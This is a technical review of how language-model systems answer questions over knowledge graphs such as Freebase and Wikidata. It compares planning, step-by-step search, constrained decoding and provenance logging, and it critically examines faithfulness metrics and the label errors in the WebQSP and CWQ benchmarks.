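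Luo and colleagues write that random plans do worse than no plans, but this is true only of WebQSP. On CWQ, the model scored 37.6 with random paths and 33.8 with none. Perhaps random walks from the question's entities sometimes pass through the answer, or through something that helps the model recall it. On WebQSP, the model did much worse with random paths than with none, so it was not simply ignoring the paths and answering from memory.

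The last two rows of the table show why the model has to read the paths. If the system returns every endpoint, it finds 79.9% of the correct answers on WebQSP, more than the full system, but fewer than half of the answers it returns are right, and on CWQ fewer than a fifth are. A plan can match many triples. In the paper's 1946 World Series question, for example, one plan leads to two stadiums. The model is quite good at discarding the wrong endpoints, but the graph doesn't determine which ones it discards.

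The planner also works with other models. With the paths as input, ChatGPT's Hits@1 rose from 66.8 to 81.5 on WebQSP and from 39.9 to 52.7 on CWQ, without further training. Flan-T5-xl, an older and weaker model, improved from 31.0 to 67.9 on WebQSP.

One example in the Reasoning on Graphs paper overstates the graph's advantage. The question was what type of government is used in the country with Northern District. ChatGPT replied that it needed to know which country this meant, and Luo and colleagues attributed that reply to a lack of knowledge. Reasoning on Graphs found that the Northern District is part of Israel and that Israel has a parliamentary system. But their system, like most in this field, starts with the question's entities already linked to the graph, so it didn't have to work out which Northern District was meant. ChatGPT had no such link, so it was reasonable for it to ask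 for clarification.

### Letting the model explore

Think-on-Graph has the model explore the graph step by step, without planning in advance. The method needs no training, so it can use any sufficiently capable model.

The method is a form of beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial paths at each step and drops the others. That number is the width, N. The maximum number of steps is the depth, D. Sun and colleagues set both to 3. On the Canberra question, the search goes like this:

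1. The model picks out the entity to start from, Canberra.
2. A program lists all the relations into and out of Canberra, using two fixed queries. From this list the model selects "capital of", "country" and "territory".
3. The program looks up where these relations lead. The first two lead to Australia and the other to the Australian Capital Territory. When a relation leads to many entities, the model also has to choose among them, but here each leads to only one.
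4. The model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. They identify the country but say nothing about its parties, so the search continues.
5. From Australia, the search reaches (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese). The model remembers that Albanese belongs to the Labor Party and gives that as the answer.

This works around the missing relation that made the query fail, but part of the answer no longer comes from the graph. The model supplied Albanese's party from its training. The answer also depends on the assumption that the prime minister's party has the majority, which is usually true in Australia but false under a minority government. A user who saw only the path would have to fill in both steps.

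Exploring is also expensive. In each round, the model needs up to N calls to choose relations, one for each entity the search has reached. It needs up to N more to choose entities, and one to judge whether the paths are enough. That makes 2N + 1 calls per round, or 2ND + D over D rounds. Writing the answer takes one more, so the limit is

2ND + D + 1.

With N = D = 3, the maximum is 18 + 3 + 1 = 22 calls, not counting the call that finds the starting entity. Most searches stop early, and Sun and colleagues report averages of 14.3 calls per question on CWQ and 11.2 on WebQSP. Hong and colleagues measured 22.6 and 15.9 for the same system. Their average of 22.6 is above the maximum, so they must have used different settings or counted calls differently.

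A variant called ToG-R reduces the number of calls to the large model to at most ND + D + 1, or 13, by keeping chains of relations and picking the entities between them at random. A small text-similarity model can also do the choosing, which leaves only D + 1 = 4 calls to the large model. But with ChatGPT as the large model, this lowered accuracy on a sample of WebQSP from 76.2 to 66.3, and widening the search to five paths recovered only about two points.

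Keeping several paths was essential to Think-on-Graph. With three paths, its accuracy was 58.8 on CWQ and 76.2 on WebQSP. When Sun and colleagues followed only the most plausible path, accuracy fell to 30.1 and 46.1, below the 37.6 and 62.0 that ChatGPT got on the same samples with no graph. A search that follows only one path can't recover from an early mistake, and the model seems to do better with no evidence than with evidence from the wrong part of the graph. Random paths had a similar effect in the WebQSP ablation of Reasoning on Graphs.

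### Accuracy, and answers from memory

Sun and colleagues compare their system with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering but has no graph to search. With GPT-4, searching the graph raised Hits@1 from 46.0 to 69.5 on CWQ and from 67.3 to 82.6 on WebQSP.

The paper is inconsistent about which version reached 69.5. The main results table and a table in the appendix list 69.5 for ToG-R and 67.6 for the full version, but the table that compares language models reverses the two labels. ToG-R is probably correct, since two of the three tables agree. All three list the 82.6 on WebQSP under the full version.

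A weaker model that used a graph could match a stronger model that did not. Llama-2, with 70 billion weights, scored 57.6 on CWQ with ToG-R, well above GPT-4's 46.0 with chain-of-thought prompting. On WebQSP the scores were much closer, 68.9 against 67.3, and Llama-2 with the full version of Think-on-Graph scored only 63.7. Exploring the graph was also not the best method for every kind of question. On SimpleQuestions, whose questions need only one hop, GPT-4 with Think-on-Graph scored 66.7, well below the 85.8 of an earlier system trained for such questions.

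Sun and colleagues also replaced Freebase with Wikidata. With ChatGPT as the model, accuracy on the WebQSP sample fell from 76.2 to 68.6, still above the 62.0 for ChatGPT alone. Part of the drop is unsurprising because the questions were written for Freebase. They also found that Wikidata's size made searching and pruning harder. Changing the graph required no retraining, which supports the claim that the model and the graph are separable.

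If the search reaches its maximum depth without finding enough information, Think-on-Graph has the model answer from memory alone. An appendix to the paper examines where the correct answers came from on three benchmarks. Roughly 20% relied only on the model's own knowledge, and around 7% needed both that knowledge and a path from the graph. In one example, where the question is which state Sampson Salter Blowers's college is in, the search finds Harvard College and the model adds that Harvard is in Massachusetts.

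For about one correct answer in five, the graph supplied no evidence. These answers are as opaque as those of a model without a graph, and editing the graph would not reliably change them. A system could at least label them to warn users. The model may have relied on memory for the remaining answers too, since the analysis did not test whether it would give the same answer with a path removed.

In the appendix, Sun and colleagues also compare the relations that the search followed with those in the benchmark's own query. Among correct answers, the relations were the same about 30% of the time and had nothing in common about 21% of the time. They take the cases with nothing in common as a sign that the system discovers new routes through the graph. That may be true of some cases, but the 21% is close to the 20% of correct answers that came from memory, and the two groups probably share some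 questions.

### Better searches with newer models

Both systems' scores are now out of date because they depended on models from 2023, such as LLaMA2-Chat-7B, ChatGPT and the original GPT-4. Later researchers have mostly kept searching the graph, but have tried to stop the search from discarding the right path.

*Paths-over-Graph* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses questions that name more than one entity, such as Sun and colleagues' example, "Who influenced Arthur Miller that was influenced by Lucian?" Think-on-Graph explores outwards from Miller and from Lucian separately. Paths-over-Graph first collects everything within three hops of the named entities, then looks for paths that pass through all of them. In this example, one such path runs through William Shakespeare, the correct answer. To limit the work, the model predicts how many hops away the answer is, and the search starts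 at that depth. A small text model then cuts the candidates to 80 paths, and the large model selects three.

With GPT-4, the system scored 96.7 on WebQSP and 81.4 on CWQ. With GPT-3.5, it scored 80.2 on CWQ questions with several entities and 70.3 on those with one. This fits the idea that extra entities help when a search uses them together.

If these paths aren't enough, Paths-over-Graph has the model predict an answer from the text it has been given and what it learned in training. The program then looks for paths that connect the prediction to the question's entities. This can catch a wrong prediction, since the graph may have no suitable path to it. But a path found this way only checks the prediction, and a reader who sees only the path can't tell that the answer didn't come from it. If every search fails, the model again uses what it learned in training.

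Hong and colleagues attribute many failures to searches that choose between candidates too early. Suppose a question asks which of a singer's songs won a certain award. After one hop, the search has a list of songs, but nothing yet distinguishes the right one because the awards are one hop further away. A system that keeps only three songs will probably drop the right one. Foresight-over-Graph expands the graph up to three hops before it chooses. A small trained network scores each triple, and the system passes information from distant entities back towards the start, so that a song connected to the right award gets a higher score. The language model then reads only the highest-scoring triples, records the useful ones, and writes new sub-questions for the next round.

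With GPT-4o, the system reached Hits@1 of 89.7 on WebQSP and 80.2 on CWQ. It averaged 2.3 model calls per question on WebQSP and 2.8 on CWQ, because the small network makes most of the choices. Removing the backward flow of information lowered the CWQ score to 68.4. The 16.58% gain the paper reports on CWQ is a relative improvement in Hit, a looser measure. In Hits@1, the system gained 7.3 points over the best earlier system in the comparison, which used a different language model, DeepSeek-V3.

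*TRACE* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the step-by-step search but gives the model more context. Before each step, the model restates the path so far in ordinary language, for example "find the director's birthplace". It also summarises finished paths and draws general lessons from them to rank later choices. With GPT-4.1, TRACE scored 91.6 on WebQSP and 76.9 on CWQ. With Llama2-13B, a far smaller model from 2023, it still scored 88.1 and 74.3. That is well above Think-on-Graph's results with GPT-4, so much of the progress seems to come from better searching rather than better models.

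| System | Source | Language model | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | Luo and colleagues | LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 85.7 | 62.6 |
| Think-on-Graph, better version | Sun and colleagues | GPT-4 | 82.6 | 69.5 |
| Paths-over-Graph | Tan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 96.7 | 81.4 |
| TRACE | Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 91.6 | 76.9 |
| Foresight-over-Graph | Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o | 89.7 | 80.2 |

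The table does not rank the systems reliably. All five papers call their scores Hits@1 or Hit@1, but Hong and colleagues list the Think-on-Graph scores and the higher Reasoning on Graphs scores under Hit, which is a more lenient count. Paths-over-Graph follows the same practice as Think-on-Graph, so its lead over the 2026 systems may come partly from the more lenient count. The newer systems also used models that have since been replaced by stronger ones.

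### Training small models to search

A developer can train a small model to explore the graph instead of prompting a large one. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model of 8 billion weights. The model has one tool, which takes a list of entities and returns the triples around them from a live copy of Freebase.

Each training question comes with a correct SPARQL query, in which every line describes a hop. The researchers give the query to a much larger model, which uses the search tool to follow it through the graph. The small model learns to imitate these searches without access to the query. This avoids a weakness of query translation, in which the model must write a complete query before seeing what the graph contains.

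After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries questions by itself and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward for one attempt is

r = g × m × f(n).

Here g is 1 if the model searched at least once and ended with a properly formatted answer, and m is 1 if the answers match the correct ones exactly. Otherwise each is 0. The factor f(n) falls slightly when the number of searches n exceeds a threshold, so correct attempts with fewer searches earn more. According to the paper, on WebQSP, CWQ and a third benchmark, GrailQA, the trained model beats every system in the comparison that prompts a large model without training it.

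The researchers describe retrieval as the model's only source of knowledge and rule out answering from memory, but the reward doesn't fully enforce this. A model that searched once, found nothing useful and then answered correctly from memory would still get full marks, and searching again could lower its reward.

*Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. (Its system, also called FoG, is unrelated to Foresight-over-Graph.) The paper calls an answer supported if running the correct query on only the triples that the agent retrieved would still produce it. If an agent answers "Madrid" to the World Cup question after retrieving only (Spain, capital, Madrid), the answer is correct and the agent did find it in the graph, but it is not supported because the agent did not retrieve the triple that names Spain as champion. The agent's evidence coverage, the share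 of the necessary triples that it retrieved, is one half.

To reward coverage, the researchers need to know which triples each question requires, so they build the questions themselves. They start with a simple question whose supporting triple they know, then replace a named entity with a description that requires another triple. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" could become "What is the capital of the country that holds the World Cup?" Each replacement adds a triple to the list of those required. In training, the agent earns a reward the first time it retrieves each triple on the list.

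On WikiWebQuestions, a benchmark based on Wikidata, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored a Hit@1 of 76.9 and retrieved 78.3% of the evidence. Without the reward for evidence, it scored 74.4 and retrieved 72.9%. The reward therefore improved coverage more than accuracy, but even with it, the agent missed more than a fifth of the evidence. On GTSQA, another Wikidata benchmark, coverage was only 58.6%.

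The same experiments re-run the two systems from 2023 with somewhat newer models. On WikiWebQuestions, Reasoning on Graphs with Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7, against 44.4 for that model alone. Think-on-Graph with GPT-4o-mini scored 72.8, but GPT-4o-mini got 68.1 with a plain prompt and no graph. On GTSQA, where the model could answer only 16.5% of the questions by itself, Think-on-Graph raised its score to 42.4. Searching a graph thus helped most where the model could answer the fewest questions alone. When a model can already answer most of the questions, a high score is weak evidence that it needed the triples it found. High evidence coverage doesn't show that it needed them either, since an agent can retrieve every necessary triple and still answer from memory.

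## Systems that restrict the model to paths in the graph

A language model given triples from a graph can still write triples that the graph lacks. For example, it may attach the wrong entity to a real relation or connect two real triples with an invented one. The invented step looks like the others, so a reader would have to look up every triple to find it. Some researchers prevent this with constrained decoding, in which a program blocks every token that would take the model off a path in the graph. Others let the model write freely but have it label where each step came from.

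### How often models invent steps

As evidence of the problem, *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that Reasoning on Graphs, the 2023 system by Luo and colleagues, still makes "33% hallucination errors". The figure comes from *FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024). Sui and colleagues checked each step, meaning one relation and the entity it leads to, in the reasoning paths that Reasoning on Graphs generated for WebQSP questions. They found that 67% of the steps matched a triple in the graph, while the other 33% either had a format error or did not exist there. The figure is therefore a share of steps, not of answers or questions, and not all of those steps were invented facts.

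It is also unclear how much harm these steps did. In Reasoning on Graphs, a program assembles the reasoning paths from real triples, so a bad plan from the model should make the search fail rather than put a false triple in the final prompt. *KG-TRACES* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such searches fail in a system that plans in the same way. For 11.5% of WebQSP questions and 32.7% of CWQ questions, the program could not follow any of the model's top three relation paths from the question's entity. These failure rates seem a better measure of the harm, since in those cases the search contributed nothing to the answer.

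### A tree of permitted paths

Graph-constrained Reasoning avoids failed plans by listing the available paths before the model writes anything. A program collects every path of up to two hops from the entities in the question, writes each one as a line of text and splits it into tokens. It stores the lines in a prefix tree, which keeps a shared beginning only once and branches where the lines differ. From the World Cup, the small graph of six triples has three such paths:

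```
World Cup → reigning champion → Spain → end
                                      → capital → Madrid → end
                                      → World Cup titles → 2 → end
```

The river Manzanares is three hops away, so it is not in the tree.

The model then writes a path token by token. At each position it computes its usual probabilities, and the program multiplies each of them by 1 if the token continues a line in the tree and by 0 if it does not. For a path w with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, and a question q, the score is

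score(w) = Π_i P(w_i | q, w₁…w_{i−1}) × C(w_i | w₁…w_{i−1}),

where C is the 1 or 0 from the tree.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country that holds the World Cup, and the model finished training before the 2026 final. To keep the example short, treat each name or relation as one token. (A real tokenizer would split many of them, and the program would check every piece.)

1. The tree allows only "World Cup" and then "reigning champion". Suppose the model would have written both anyway, with probability 1.
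2. The model now gives "Argentina" a probability of 0.9 and "Spain" 0.05. Only Spain is in the tree, so the program blocks Argentina.
3. After Spain, the model gives "capital" 0.7, "World Cup titles" 0.05, ending the path 0.1 and "largest city" 0.15. The graph has no "largest city" relation, so the program blocks that token and keeps the other three options.
4. After "capital" the only option is "Madrid", which the model gives 0.9. After "World Cup titles" it is "2", which the model gives 0.4.

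If the model always ends a path when nothing else can follow, the path to Madrid scores 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.0315. The path that stops at Spain scores 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the one to the number of titles scores 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.001. The three scores add up to less than 4% because the model put most of its probability on Argentina, but only their order matters, and the path to Madrid ranks first.

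The model in this example writes "Spain" although it still assigns "Argentina" a higher probability. Wherever the tree has a single continuation, the model is in effect copying from the graph, and its own probabilities affect the path only at the branches. The constraint ends with the path, so the model could still write "Buenos Aires" as its candidate answer.

The number of paths grows quickly with their length. If every entity had 30 outgoing triples, there would be 900 two-hop paths and 27,000 three-hop paths from each one. Luo and colleagues got their best results on WebQSP with a limit of two hops and think longer paths add noise. Building a tree took them about 0.28 seconds, including recognising the question's entities and finding them in the graph. They kept the two-hop limit for CWQ, although some of its questions need three hops or more. On those questions the system's F1 was 43.8,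 compared with 62.4 on two-hop questions. It presumably got some of them right because the answer was close to another entity in the question, or because a model had learned it in training.

The tree is separate from the model, so a developer can build a new tree from a different graph without retraining the model. Luo and colleagues tried this with ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts, and with a medical graph, using 100 questions for each. With ChatGPT writing the final answers, accuracy rose from 79% to 85% on the common-sense questions but only from 64% to 66% on the medical ones.

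### Choosing among real paths

A constrained model still has to choose the right path, and models not trained on this task did it badly. Luo and colleagues had several models write paths under the constraint for WebQSP questions, then passed the paths to ChatGPT for the final answer. ChatGPT answered 59.3% of the questions correctly with no paths, but only 38.5% with paths from a Llama-3.1 of 70 billion weights that had not been trained on the task. Real but irrelevant paths therefore seem to have been worse than none. With paths from a model of half a billion weights that had been trained on the task, ChatGPT answered 87.5% correctly.

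The training set's approximately 210,000 examples pair questions with the shortest paths from the questions' entities to the correct answers. As with Reasoning on Graphs, some of these paths may be poor reasons for the answer.

The full system uses two models. The first, a trained Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights, runs a beam search through the tree and produces ten paths in a single call, each with a candidate answer. The second, a general model (ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini), reads all ten and writes the final answer. This second model is unconstrained, so it can combine several paths, ignore them or use its own memory.

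The second model, ChatGPT, mainly discards wrong candidates. When Luo and colleagues removed it and took the first model's candidates as the answers, recall on CWQ fell only slightly, from 66.6 to 64.3, but precision fell from 61.1 to 32.8. When they instead removed the first model and gave ChatGPT every two-hop path, F1 on CWQ fell from 60.9 to 37.5, so ChatGPT needed the paths to be narrowed down first.

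The best scores on Hit, the more lenient measure, were 92.6 on WebQSP, with ChatGPT as the second model, and 75.8 on CWQ, with GPT-4o-mini. The best competing systems scored 90.7 and 69.5. The lead in F1 was smaller, at 0.6 points on WebQSP and 1.3 on CWQ. How much the paths helped GPT-4o-mini on CWQ is unclear, because the results table lists the same unaided scores for it on both benchmarks (63.8 Hit and 40.5 F1), which looks like a copying error. ChatGPT's scores do not have this problem, and its Hit score on CWQ rose from 34.7 to 72.7.

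The system is also much cheaper to run than one in which the model explores the graph step by step. Luo and colleagues measured the average cost of a WebQSP question:

| System | Model calls | Seconds | Input tokens | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | 2 | 3.6 | 231 | 92.6 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 2 | 2.6 | 521 | 85.7 |
| Think-on-Graph | 11.6 | 16.1 | 7,069 | 75.1 |

However, Think-on-Graph needs no training, while the 8-billion-parameter model took 14.5 hours to train on two A100 GPUs. Most of the saving comes from not asking the model to make a decision at every hop. Reasoning on Graphs doesn't do that either, and the constraint adds about a second per question compared with that system.

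### What "100% faithful" counts

Luo and colleagues report a "faithful reasoning ratio" of 100% on both benchmarks. This ratio is the share of correct answers that come with a grounded path, meaning one that exists in the graph. The program allows only grounded paths, so the ratio would be 100% for wrong answers too, and a lower result would have meant a bug.

In the experiment without the constraint, accuracy and the share of grounded paths (those that exist in the graph) both fell considerably on WebQSP. On CWQ, accuracy barely changed, but the share of grounded paths among the correct answers fell to 48.1%.

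Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model can reach a correct answer through untrustworthy reasoning. But the result also raises a doubt about the constrained system. If the answers on CWQ were about as accurate with invented paths as with real ones, many of them may not have depended on the path in either case. The constraint would then have corrected the explanation without changing how the system found the answer.

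One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. The question is where JaMarcus Russell, an American football player, is from. Without the constraint, the model wrote a path that gave his place of birth as Tampa, then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct. The answer contradicted the path, so it must have come from somewhere else, probably the model's memory. With the constraint, the path ended at Mobile and the answer matched it. But the model could evidently produce "Mobile" without a correct path, so the example can't show that it used the path the second time.

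Blocking invented paths may even remove a useful warning, because every answer, right or wrong, then comes with a path that is in the graph. Without the constraint, a program could flag any answer whose path is not in the graph, although on CWQ it would also have flagged half of the correct answers.

### Real paths that don't support the answer

The paper's example of a success is the question "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?" Without the constraint, the model invented a daughter and a mother for her, and gave the wrong name. With it, the model wrote this path:

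Niall Ferguson → children → Thomas Ferguson → parents → Ayaan Hirsi Ali

Both triples are in Freebase, so the path is grounded, and the answer is right because Hirsi Ali is Ferguson's wife. But the path does not justify the answer, because it shows only that they have a child together, and people who have a child together are not always married. For somebody with children from an earlier marriage, the same two relations would also lead to a former spouse. Here they also lead back to Ferguson, who is one of Thomas's parents.

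Training on shortest paths probably encourages this. Freebase stores a marriage as its own entity, so the path from a husband to his wife takes two hops through their marriage, and also two through a child. Both are shortest paths, so both would count as equally good in the training data.

Other grounded paths led to wrong answers. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed a government position to its jurisdiction and answered "Queensland", but the correct answer was the district of South Brisbane. When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, it answered "Ken Barlow", because the graph did not contain the actor's name. Luo and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of failure and also warn that a path can be grounded in an incorrect fact in the graph.

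They tried to measure whether the paths make sense by having a language model rate their logical coherence from 1 to 5. The average was 3.9. A 4 means that a path is mostly coherent "with minor assumptions or weak steps", which describes the Ferguson path quite well.

Sui and colleagues' system, FiDeLiS, builds a similar judgement into the search, which extends a path one real triple at a time. After each step, the model turns the question into a statement and judges whether it follows from the path so far, and the search stops only when it does. With a strict check, the search would reject the route through Ferguson's child and continue looking for a marriage. When they removed this check, Hits@1 with GPT-3.5 fell from 79.3 to 74.1 on WebQSP and from 63.1 to 57.2 on CWQ. The same language model chooses the steps and judges them, so it may accept its own weak reasoning. Step-by-step search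 also requires the repeated model calls that the prefix tree avoided, averaging 10.7 per WebQSP question.

### Training a model to label its steps

KG-TRACES trains a model to label each step of its written reasoning as taken from the graph or inferred from its own knowledge, but doesn't block either kind of step. The model also labels whether each step was useful for reaching the answer. If the labels were reliable, a reader would know which steps to look up in the graph and which to treat with more caution.

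Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on three tasks: proposing relation paths, proposing whole chains of triples, and writing labelled reasoning. A larger model wrote the training examples for the last task, given the question, the correct answer and some candidate paths. The labels therefore reflect the larger model's judgement about an explanation it wrote with access to the correct answer, and do not record where the small model gets its facts.

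People checked 150 of the examples and found the reasoning sound and factually correct in 86% of those from WebQSP and 83% of those from CWQ. The small model therefore also learned from some faulty explanations.

With paths from the graph, the trained model reached Hits@1 of 87.1 on WebQSP and 65.6 on CWQ. The labels don't explain these scores. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the scores rose slightly, to 88.1 and 68.1. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen model came from training rather than from the graph:

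| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no paths | 45.7 | 20.2 |
| Trained model, no paths | 76.6 | 56.5 |
| Trained model, paths from the graph | 87.1 | 65.6 |

Wu and colleagues tested the labels on 300 answers that contained both kinds of step. They hid the labels and used a newer language model, GPT6-Sol, to judge whether the supplied paths supported each claim. It found support for 1,414 of the 1,745 claims labelled as coming from the graph (81.0%) and 212 of the 814 labelled as inferred (26.0%).

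Wu and colleagues conclude that the labels largely reflect the source of each claim. But a reader who relied on the labels to find unsupported claims would miss more than a third of them. Of the 933 claims that the paths did not support, 331 were labelled as coming from the graph and 602 as inferred.

A program could catch many of these errors by looking up each claim that the model attributes to the graph, but it could not determine what the model relied on. The judge tested only whether the paths supported a claim, and a model can state a fact from memory even when that fact is also in its prompt. The test also left out the usefulness labels, which would be harder to check because they concern what the answer depended on.

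### Recording the source in the program

The program that runs the search can also record where an answer came from, so nobody has to rely on the model's account. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) does this with a system that needs no training. In its example, the task is to find all the American directors who have worked with a Best Actor Oscar winner. The model first builds a chain of relations from the award to its winners and then to the directors they worked with. It then builds another chain from the directors to their nationality. The program turns both chains into one SPARQL query, and the database returns the answer.

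Liu and colleagues object that earlier systems check only part of such a question against the graph. Think-on-Graph might keep three of the 97 winners at the first hop and miss every director who worked only with the others. The model might also judge nationality from memory and count Tom Hooper, who is British, as American.

When the system can't build a chain, it relies more on the model. If it has the list of directors but can't build the nationality chain, the model filters the list from memory. If it can't build the first chain either, the model answers the whole question from memory. The program logs which of these happened and scores each answer 1 if it came entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model filtered a list from the graph, and 0 if it came from memory. The knowledge-grounded rate is the average of these scores.

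With GPT-4.1-mini, the system's rate was 90.4% on WebQSP and 69.1% on CWQ. Plan-on-Graph, which explores the graph and revises its plan along the way, had rates of 63.3% and 37.1%, and Think-on-Graph had 30.3% on CWQ. Even for the best of the three, at least 30.9% of the CWQ answers did not come entirely from the graph. Graph-constrained Reasoning was not in this comparison. It scored 100% for paths, but an unconstrained model writes its final answers, so most of them would probably count as only partly grounded.

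Liu and colleagues also multiply the rate by F1 to get a single score for accuracy and grounding. This score doesn't show which answers were grounded. If a system takes half of its answers from the graph and half from memory, and gets all of one half right and all of the other wrong, it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 whichever half is right. The log, which has one entry per answer, would be more useful for deciding which answers to check.

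An entry of 1 in that log is stronger evidence than a label written by a model, because the database computed the answer from the triples that matched the query. But a query that misrepresents the question can also get a 1, such as one that searches for Niall Ferguson's wife among the parents of his children.

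## What the question-answering benchmarks measure

Most of the scores given so far come from WebQSP and CWQ, whose questions originated in Google's search suggestions. Researchers collected suggested questions for an earlier dataset, WebQuestions, and paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer them. For WebQSP, published in 2016, annotators also gave each question a SPARQL query that finds its answer in Freebase. CWQ followed in 2018. A program made WebQSP's queries harder, for example by adding a condition or asking for the largest item, and turned each new query into a clumsy English question, which crowdworkers rephrased.

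*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested a system on one or both sets. Researchers use these sets partly out of habit, since a new system needs a score that readers can compare with those of older systems. The queries also show a route from each question to its answer, which researchers can use to train a system or check its search. Hong and colleagues still used both sets in 2026, with the original Freebase.

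### A graph that closed in 2015

Both benchmarks are built on Freebase, which Google closed to edits in March 2015, before either appeared. Zhang and colleagues say maintenance ended in 2016, perhaps counting from a later stage of the shutdown.

A frozen graph makes experiments repeatable, because a system from 2026 can search the same facts as one from 2023. But no fact changes between training and testing, so the scores don't measure how a system handles new facts, and a model that had memorised all of Freebase could score 100% even if it could never learn anything else.

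Because the answer key is frozen, some correct answers also count as errors. WebQSP includes the question "Who is the president of Peru now?", and its listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. It also lists Lamar Odom as Khloé Kardashian's husband, although they divorced in 2016. A system with an up-to-date graph would be marked wrong on both questions.

### What an audit of the answers found

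Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand. Two annotators reviewed each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 52% of 100 WebQSP questions and 49.3% of 300 CWQ questions correct. With samples of this size, the true figures could easily be 10 points higher or lower for WebQSP and 6 points higher or lower for CWQ. The paper reports an average of 57% across the datasets, though the figures in its table average about 56%.

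Some of the benchmark answers are wrong. WebQSP gives 2005 as the answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" One CWQ question asks for the time zone of a place whose time zone is Central Western, but the answer key lists three forms of government. Other answers are out of date or incomplete.

In other cases the question is flawed. In "What does George Wilson do for a living?", the name could refer to several athletes, a character in *The Great Gatsby* or the neighbour in *Dennis the Menace*. Another question is about what to do in Atlanta today with children. The audit's percentages cover both bad answers and bad questions, so they don't mean that half of the answer key is false.

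Several systems nevertheless score above 90 on WebQSP. If the audited sample is representative, 48 of every 100 questions would fail the audit, and a system that scores 90 must match the key on at least 38 of them. Some of those matches are correct answers to questions whose key omits other correct answers. Others probably occur because the system searches the same graph that supplied the key and finds the same mistake. A high score therefore shows agreement with Freebase and its annotators, but not necessarily correctness.

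Scoring adds further errors. The answer key lists "Mobile" as where JaMarcus Russell is from, so a program that requires an exact match would reject "Mobile, Alabama". Other programs are too lenient. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined the code behind several published systems in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* and found that Reasoning on Graphs reports Hits@1 but counts a question as correct if a right answer appears anywhere in the output. Such a rule would accept "not Barack Obama" when the correct answer is "Barack Obama". Hong and colleagues therefore list the system's published scores under the looser measure, Hit.

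### New questions with checked answers

Zhang and colleagues built a new dataset, KGQAGen-10k, from Wikidata instead of correcting WebQSP or CWQ. A program starts from an entity with an important Wikipedia article and collects some of the triples around it. GPT-4.1 requests more triples until it judges that they support a question of at least two hops, then writes the question, its answers and a SPARQL query. The program runs the query, allows up to three attempts to repair it, and keeps the question only if the results match the answers. Of 15,451 questions, 10,787 passed. People checked 300 of these and found 96.3% correct.

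The systems did much worse on these questions than on WebQSP. These are Hits@1 scores with exact matching:

| What the model had | LLaMA2-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 7.2 | 47.9 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 21.3 | – |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | – | 52.5 |
| Think-on-Graph | – | 52.6 |
| Plan-on-Graph | – | 54.0 |
| The necessary triples, with no search | 73.1 | 89.6 |

Searching the graph added at most about 6 points to GPT-4o's score, while giving it the right triples added almost 42, so the weak point seems to be finding them. When a language model judged whether differently worded answers meant the same thing, the score rose to 57.5 for GPT-4o alone and 64.0 for Plan-on-Graph, so the gap hardly changed.

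These low scores don't prove that bad labels had inflated the old scores, because the new questions differ in other ways too. They come from a different graph, and all of them need at least two hops, while most WebQSP questions need only one.

### Deleting the triples that a question needs

Zhou and colleagues point out that the builders of these benchmarks kept only the questions whose queries returned an answer from the graph. Luo and colleagues also assume that the answer is an entity in the graph. A system tested this way never has to recognise that the graph lacks the answer, although any large graph has gaps.

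To see what gaps do, researchers delete triples and run the systems again. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, an earlier paper by much the same team, tried this on both benchmarks. In one version they removed up to 20% of all triples at random. In another they found the shortest paths from each question's entity to its answer, picked one path and deleted one triple from it. They tested Reasoning on Graphs, Think-on-Graph with a Llama-2 model, and G-Retriever, which selects a compact subgraph and passes it to the model in encoded form. Accuracy here is the average share of a question's correct answers that appear anywhere in the output. On WebQSP it was:

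| System | Full graph | 20% deleted | One path broken | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 76.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.2 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| G-Retriever | 53.4 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 29.7 |

Reasoning on Graphs and Think-on-Graph both did better with a damaged graph than with none, but losing one triple per question removed about 43% of the graph's benefit for Reasoning on Graphs and about 62% for Think-on-Graph. Breaking a path hurt Reasoning on Graphs less on CWQ, where its accuracy fell from 57.5 to 53.0.

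One question requires naming the country where Justin Bieber was born. After the researchers deleted the triple giving his nationality as Canadian, all three systems failed, although the graph still recorded that he was born in London, Ontario, and that the city is in Canada. Reasoning on Graphs answered "London". The remaining path was arguably better evidence than the deleted triple, since people aren't always citizens of the country where they were born.

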